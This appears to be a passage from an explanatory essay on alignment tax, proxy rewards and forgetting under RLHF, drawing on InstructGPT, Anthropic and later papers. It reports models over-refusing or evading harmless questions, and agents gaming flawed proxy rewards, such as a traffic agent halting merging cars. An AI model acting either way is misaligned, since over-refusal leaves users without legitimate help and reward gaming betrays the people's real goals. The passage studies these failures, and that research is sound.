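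The recovery was less complete without solved examples in the prompt. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the RLHF model scored 13.1, and the RLHF model trained with added pretraining text scored 15.2.

The extra term made little difference to raters' preferences, so a developer who looked only at those preferences would have missed that one model was about 18 points worse than the other on SQuAD.

A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. Raising it to as much as 100 times its usual strength in a 1.3-billion-parameter model significantly lowered the reward and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP. One likely reason is that the penalty compares the policy with its reference model only on customers' prompts, which included few reading exercises. Pretraining text covers a much wider range. In the later experiments with goblins, a penalty also worked best when applied outside the training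 prompts.

In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, reinforcement learning may not have caused most of the loss in performance. When given solved examples, GPT-3 scored 58.9 on SQuAD, the model trained only by imitation scored 46.6, and the RLHF model scored 48.1.

### Attributes that share limited resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse what happens when a proxy reward leaves out some of the things people value. They describe the world as a list of attributes, such as the quality of an online discussion or the revenue from adverts. People want more of every attribute, but a shared limit prevents them all from growing forever. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes and rises whenever one of those increases.

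By their first theorem, if optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum in the final state, lowering it slightly would free some of the shared resource without affecting the proxy. Spending that resource on a measured attribute would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been the best available.

In one example, 12 units of effort are divided among four attributes, and the true value is the sum of the square roots of the units spent on each. So each further unit spent on an attribute adds less value than the one before. The proxy counts only two of the attributes.

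| Units for each measured attribute | Units for each omitted attribute | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.00 | 6.47 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 6.93 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.00 | 6.83 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.47 | 6.47 |
| 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The even split gives the highest true value. Moving two units out of each omitted attribute from there lowers the true value by only 7%, but moving the last unit lowers it by another 24%. The proxy rises at every step. If a system starts in the first row, where the measured attributes have fewer units than the omitted ones, the true value rises at first and then falls. This pattern resembles the over-optimisation of a reward model, but here the proxy measures its two attributes perfectly.

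In this example the true value cannot fall below 4.90, because the omitted attributes cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers cases where the loss has no limit. It requires that the omitted attributes can become extremely bad, and that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns and rising costs can satisfy the second condition.

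In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the same problem among employees. When an employer pays workers for only some of their tasks, the workers have a reason to put more effort into those tasks and less into the others.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the system leave attributes omitted from the proxy unchanged, and that people keep changing which attributes the proxy includes. The two remedies work best together. Suppose two attributes have 4 units each and two others have 2 each. A new proxy covers one attribute from each pair, and the system optimises those two while holding the others fixed. It moves one unit from the larger to the smaller, leaving 3 in each. Repeating this with the remaining two attributes restores the even split. But holding an attribute fixed requires detecting changes in it, which is hard if nobody has thought to list it.

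### Whether abilities compete in a language model

The theorem applies to language models only where improving one behaviour must eventually worsen another. This can be strictly true on a single prompt, because the probabilities of all answers add up to one. If refusals become more likely, other responses become less likely. In a 200-word answer, more reassurance also leaves less room for warnings.

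Brainstorming and French translation, however, involve different prompts. Training on one can harm the other because they share parameters, but a network may have enough capacity to improve at both.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a study at Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that the effect of RLHF on other abilities depended on model size. Their smaller models did much worse on many tests after RLHF, a loss known as an alignment tax. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before on tests without solved examples, and as well as before on tests with them. Bai and colleagues warn that results from small models alone could mislead. RLHF on ordinary conversation even improved the programming of models already trained on code, presumably because they became better at following instructions. Adding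 comparisons of summaries to the preference data harmed neither summarising nor conversation.

Model size cannot fully explain the difference, since InstructGPT's largest model had 175 billion parameters and still lost ability. The two groups also used different training methods and mostly different tests. Bai and colleagues' general benchmarks did not include SQuAD, DROP or translation, where InstructGPT's losses were largest. Their conclusion that alignment training has "essentially no cost to performance" therefore applies only to the abilities they tested.

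The pretraining mix restored much of InstructGPT's reading and translation ability without making its answers noticeably less popular. This is further evidence against strict competition, since most of the loss was not necessary to please raters. The theorem is more useful for explaining why a reward doesn't protect an ability it leaves out than for explaining whether that ability declines, which depends on how training affects the rest of the network.

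Flawed proxies don't always do harm in simpler systems either. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and a video game. Larger agents earned more proxy reward but less true reward in only five of the nine cases.

The type of flaw seemed to matter. Four of the proxies included the right goals but weighted them wrongly, and only one of these led to a fall in true reward. The other five left out a goal, replaced it or measured it in too few places, and four of them led to a fall. In the epidemic simulation, for instance, the proxy ignored the political damage from restrictions. The larger agent imposed restrictions before the public could see many signs of infection, which kept hospital use and average restrictions low but caused a lot of political damage.

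The count comes mainly from changing the size of the agent. In the video game, one of the wrongly weighted rewards looked harmless as agent size changed, but longer training on it lowered the true reward. Pan and colleagues also saw sudden changes in four of the nine cases. In one, the proxy rewarded the average speed of traffic instead of short journeys. Small agents let cars merge onto a motorway, but larger ones stopped the merging cars altogether, because this kept the more numerous cars already on the road moving quickly. A developer watching the smaller agents would have had little warning of this change.

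### Evasive replies and harmless questions

A model can also stop being useful by declining to use an ability it has. For the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers ask a model for help with ordinary tasks and choose the better of two answers. For the harmlessness part, the crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour, for example by asking for help robbing a bank, and chose the more harmful answer. The researchers mostly let the crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful.

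Reward models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. An answer that explains how to do something tends to be preferred when the task is harmless and rejected when it is dangerous. Reward models trained on both kinds did well on both. The larger ones did especially well and were less sensitive to the proportion of each kind.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that the assistant trained on the mixed data often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributes this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests.

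That choice was reasonable on the requests they saw. If one answer helps with a robbery and the other changes the subject, the evasive one is better. But the comparison does not show whether evasion is better than a polite refusal with reasons, or how the model should treat a harmless question that resembles a dangerous one. Neither dataset covers such questions, so the reward model's score for them has to be extrapolated. *Constitutional AI* aimed for an assistant that would still refuse unethical requests but would always engage with the user and explain its objections.

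Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had also warned that models trained to refuse some requests might over-generalise and refuse innocent ones. InstructGPT usually complied even with harmful requests, but it had a milder form of the problem. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers suspect that this came partly from their instructions, which told raters to reward humility about what a model knows.

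Tests of over-refusal, such as XSTest, include both safe questions that sound dangerous, like how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and requests that a model should refuse. Both are necessary because a model could get a perfect score on the dangerous requests by refusing everything, or on the safe questions by refusing nothing.

One of InstructGPT's truthfulness tests shows why a developer needs to look at both sides. The prompt told models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. With 6 billion parameters, GPT-3 gave true replies 41% of the time and the model trained with ordinary RLHF 93%. But the share of replies that were both true and informative fell slightly, from 21% to 19%. (At 175 billion parameters, both figures rose.)

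Scores on such tests do not translate directly into refusal rates in everyday use. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. On a test with 100 of each, 3 of its 98 refusals would be mistakes. If just 1% of real requests are harmful, the model would refuse 95 harmful requests and 297 harmless ones out of every 10,000, so about three-quarters of its refusals would be mistakes. Real figures also depend on how often people ask borderline questions, which these tests deliberately over-represent.

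Chatbot Arena's voters dislike refusals so much that they often prefer toxic answers, so adding votes from ordinary users does not settle which requests a model should refuse. Developers could instead collect comparisons on borderline requests and tell raters which of those requests the model should answer. Ouyang and colleagues suggest making refusal policies adjustable, because the same answer can carry different risks in different products.

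### Averaging the old and new weights

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared ways to reduce the loss of abilities when a model is trained on human feedback. They took a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model that had already learned to follow instructions and trained it on Anthropic's preference data. In each round, OpenLLaMA wrote several answers to a prompt, a reward model picked the best, and OpenLLaMA learned to imitate it. As the reward rose, scores on reading and translation kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

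Stopping early, penalising changes to the model's weights and training only a small set of additional weights all reduced the tax. But each also lowered the reward. The best trade-off came from a very simple method, which averages the model's weights before and after RLHF:

new weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after.

Setting α = 0 gives the old model, and α = 1 gives the new one. Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which by this formula keeps only a fifth of the change RLHF made to each weight. They report that this consistently reduced the alignment tax without lowering the reward.

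The effect of averaging varied by layer. When the researchers averaged only the layers nearest the input, both the reward and the scores on other tasks improved. They suggest that these layers represent basic features, such as word meanings, which help with both conversation and translation. If so, averaging gives the model a more varied set of useful features. The result is also evidence against a strict trade-off, since the model after RLHF could still improve on both.

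Lin and colleagues therefore divided the network into three parts and chose a separate α for each, keeping the average fixed. They tested the method on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are small, and without the scores from before DPO we cannot tell what share of the tax the method recovered. Lin and colleagues say it does not eliminate the tax.

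They also tried replaying pretraining text, which had helped InstructGPT. Even with four times as much replayed text as preference data, it did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. The replayed sample covered only about 0.01% of the original pretraining data, so it probably missed much of what the model could lose. Averaging doesn't need the pretraining data, which developers often don't have when they start from someone else's model.

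### When reinforcement learning forgets less

Training a model to imitate sample answers can damage its existing abilities more than reinforcement learning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, using either imitation or reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. They then tested unrelated abilities, such as programming, general knowledge and common sense. When models were equally skilled at the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning had kept more of their earlier abilities. In mathematics, imitation sharply lowered scores on the other tests even when it improved mathematical performance only slightly.

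The explanation is how far each method moves the model. For example, a base policy might answer a question correctly in a short form 30% of the time, correctly in a long form 10% of the time, and wrongly the remaining 60%. A reward for correctness is the same for both forms, so in the ideal case reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and keeps the proportions of the right ones, giving 75% short and 25% long. The KL divergence from the base policy is then ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. If every sample answer happens to be long, a model that imitates them perfectly is also always right, but it gives only the long form, and its divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30.

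Shenfeld and colleagues proved in a simplified setting that reinforcement learning with this kind of reward converges on the successful policy closest to its starting policy. In their experiments, the KL divergence on the new task predicted how much the model forgot of old ones. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition network, where measures of change in the weights explained at most 58%. A developer could therefore measure the divergence on the training prompts to get a warning of forgetting, without testing every ability the model might lose.

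In the image experiment, the network learned to say whether a digit was even or odd, and any digit with the right parity counted as a correct answer. The researchers then measured how well it still recognised clothes. Training it to imitate arbitrary correct labels caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did, but training it to imitate the correct labels closest to its existing answers caused less. Forgetting therefore depended more on which answers the network learned than on the training method.

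A preference reward may not offer the same protection. A reward for success stops pushing the model to change once every answer is correct. A reward model nearly always scores some answers above others, so the model being trained can still raise its reward by changing. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower forgetting in reinforcement learning to the model learning from its own answers. Lin and colleagues' model also learned this way, yet its reading and translation kept getting worse as the reward rose. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test preference rewards on language models, and they leave open whether their result holds for much larger models.

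### Erased abilities and abilities not shown

Lin et al. and Shenfeld et al. both measure forgetting as a drop in test scores. A score can drop because training has removed an ability or because the model no longer uses it in that situation. The difference matters to developers because a better prompt can bring back an unused ability but not one that has been removed.

Changing the prompt is the cheapest way to check. Ouyang and colleagues gave the same tests with and without solved examples, which show the model what kind of answer to give. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models:

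| Model | DROP, no examples | DROP, with examples | Translation, no examples | Translation, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 27.5 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Imitation only | 15.8 | 35.9 | 36.9 | 35.1 |
| RLHF | 13.1 | 27.8 | 24.2 | 26.6 |

The imitation model seemed to have lost almost half of GPT-3's score on DROP, but it scored slightly higher than GPT-3 when given four example passages, so it had kept the ability without showing it. After RLHF, examples closed only about half of the gap on DROP and very little of the gap in translation, so those losses were harder to reverse.

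The lower scores may not reflect lost knowledge. The tests cut off each answer at the first line break, so they would have discarded any translation that came after an introductory line. Extra words also lower the score on DROP. If the correct answer is "25 to 44", the reply "The second largest group was people aged 25 to 44" earns only about half marks. RLHF often makes answers longer, and a few examples may not fully reverse that. Having people check the answers for accuracy would separate this effect from real mistakes.

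If no prompt brings back a lost ability, a developer can check for it by sampling many answers to each question. Suppose that training reduces the chance of a correct translation from 60% to 5%. A test with one attempt per question would show a large drop, but 50 attempts would include at least one correct translation 92% of the time. This method works only for abilities that guessing cannot imitate, because 50 random guesses at a multiple-choice question would almost certainly include the right answer.

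Retraining gives stronger evidence of whether a model still has an ability it seems to have lost. The developer trains the model briefly on the lost task and counts how many examples it needs to return to its old score. A comparable model that never had the ability trains on the same examples. If the first model recovers after a few hundred examples and the second needs many thousands to reach the same score, the first had kept much of the ability. Weight averaging cannot test this, because it puts back part of the old model, including anything that training had removed.

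Unnecessary refusals are usually easier to diagnose. If a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process but answers when the user writes "stop" instead of "kill", it can still give the explanation.
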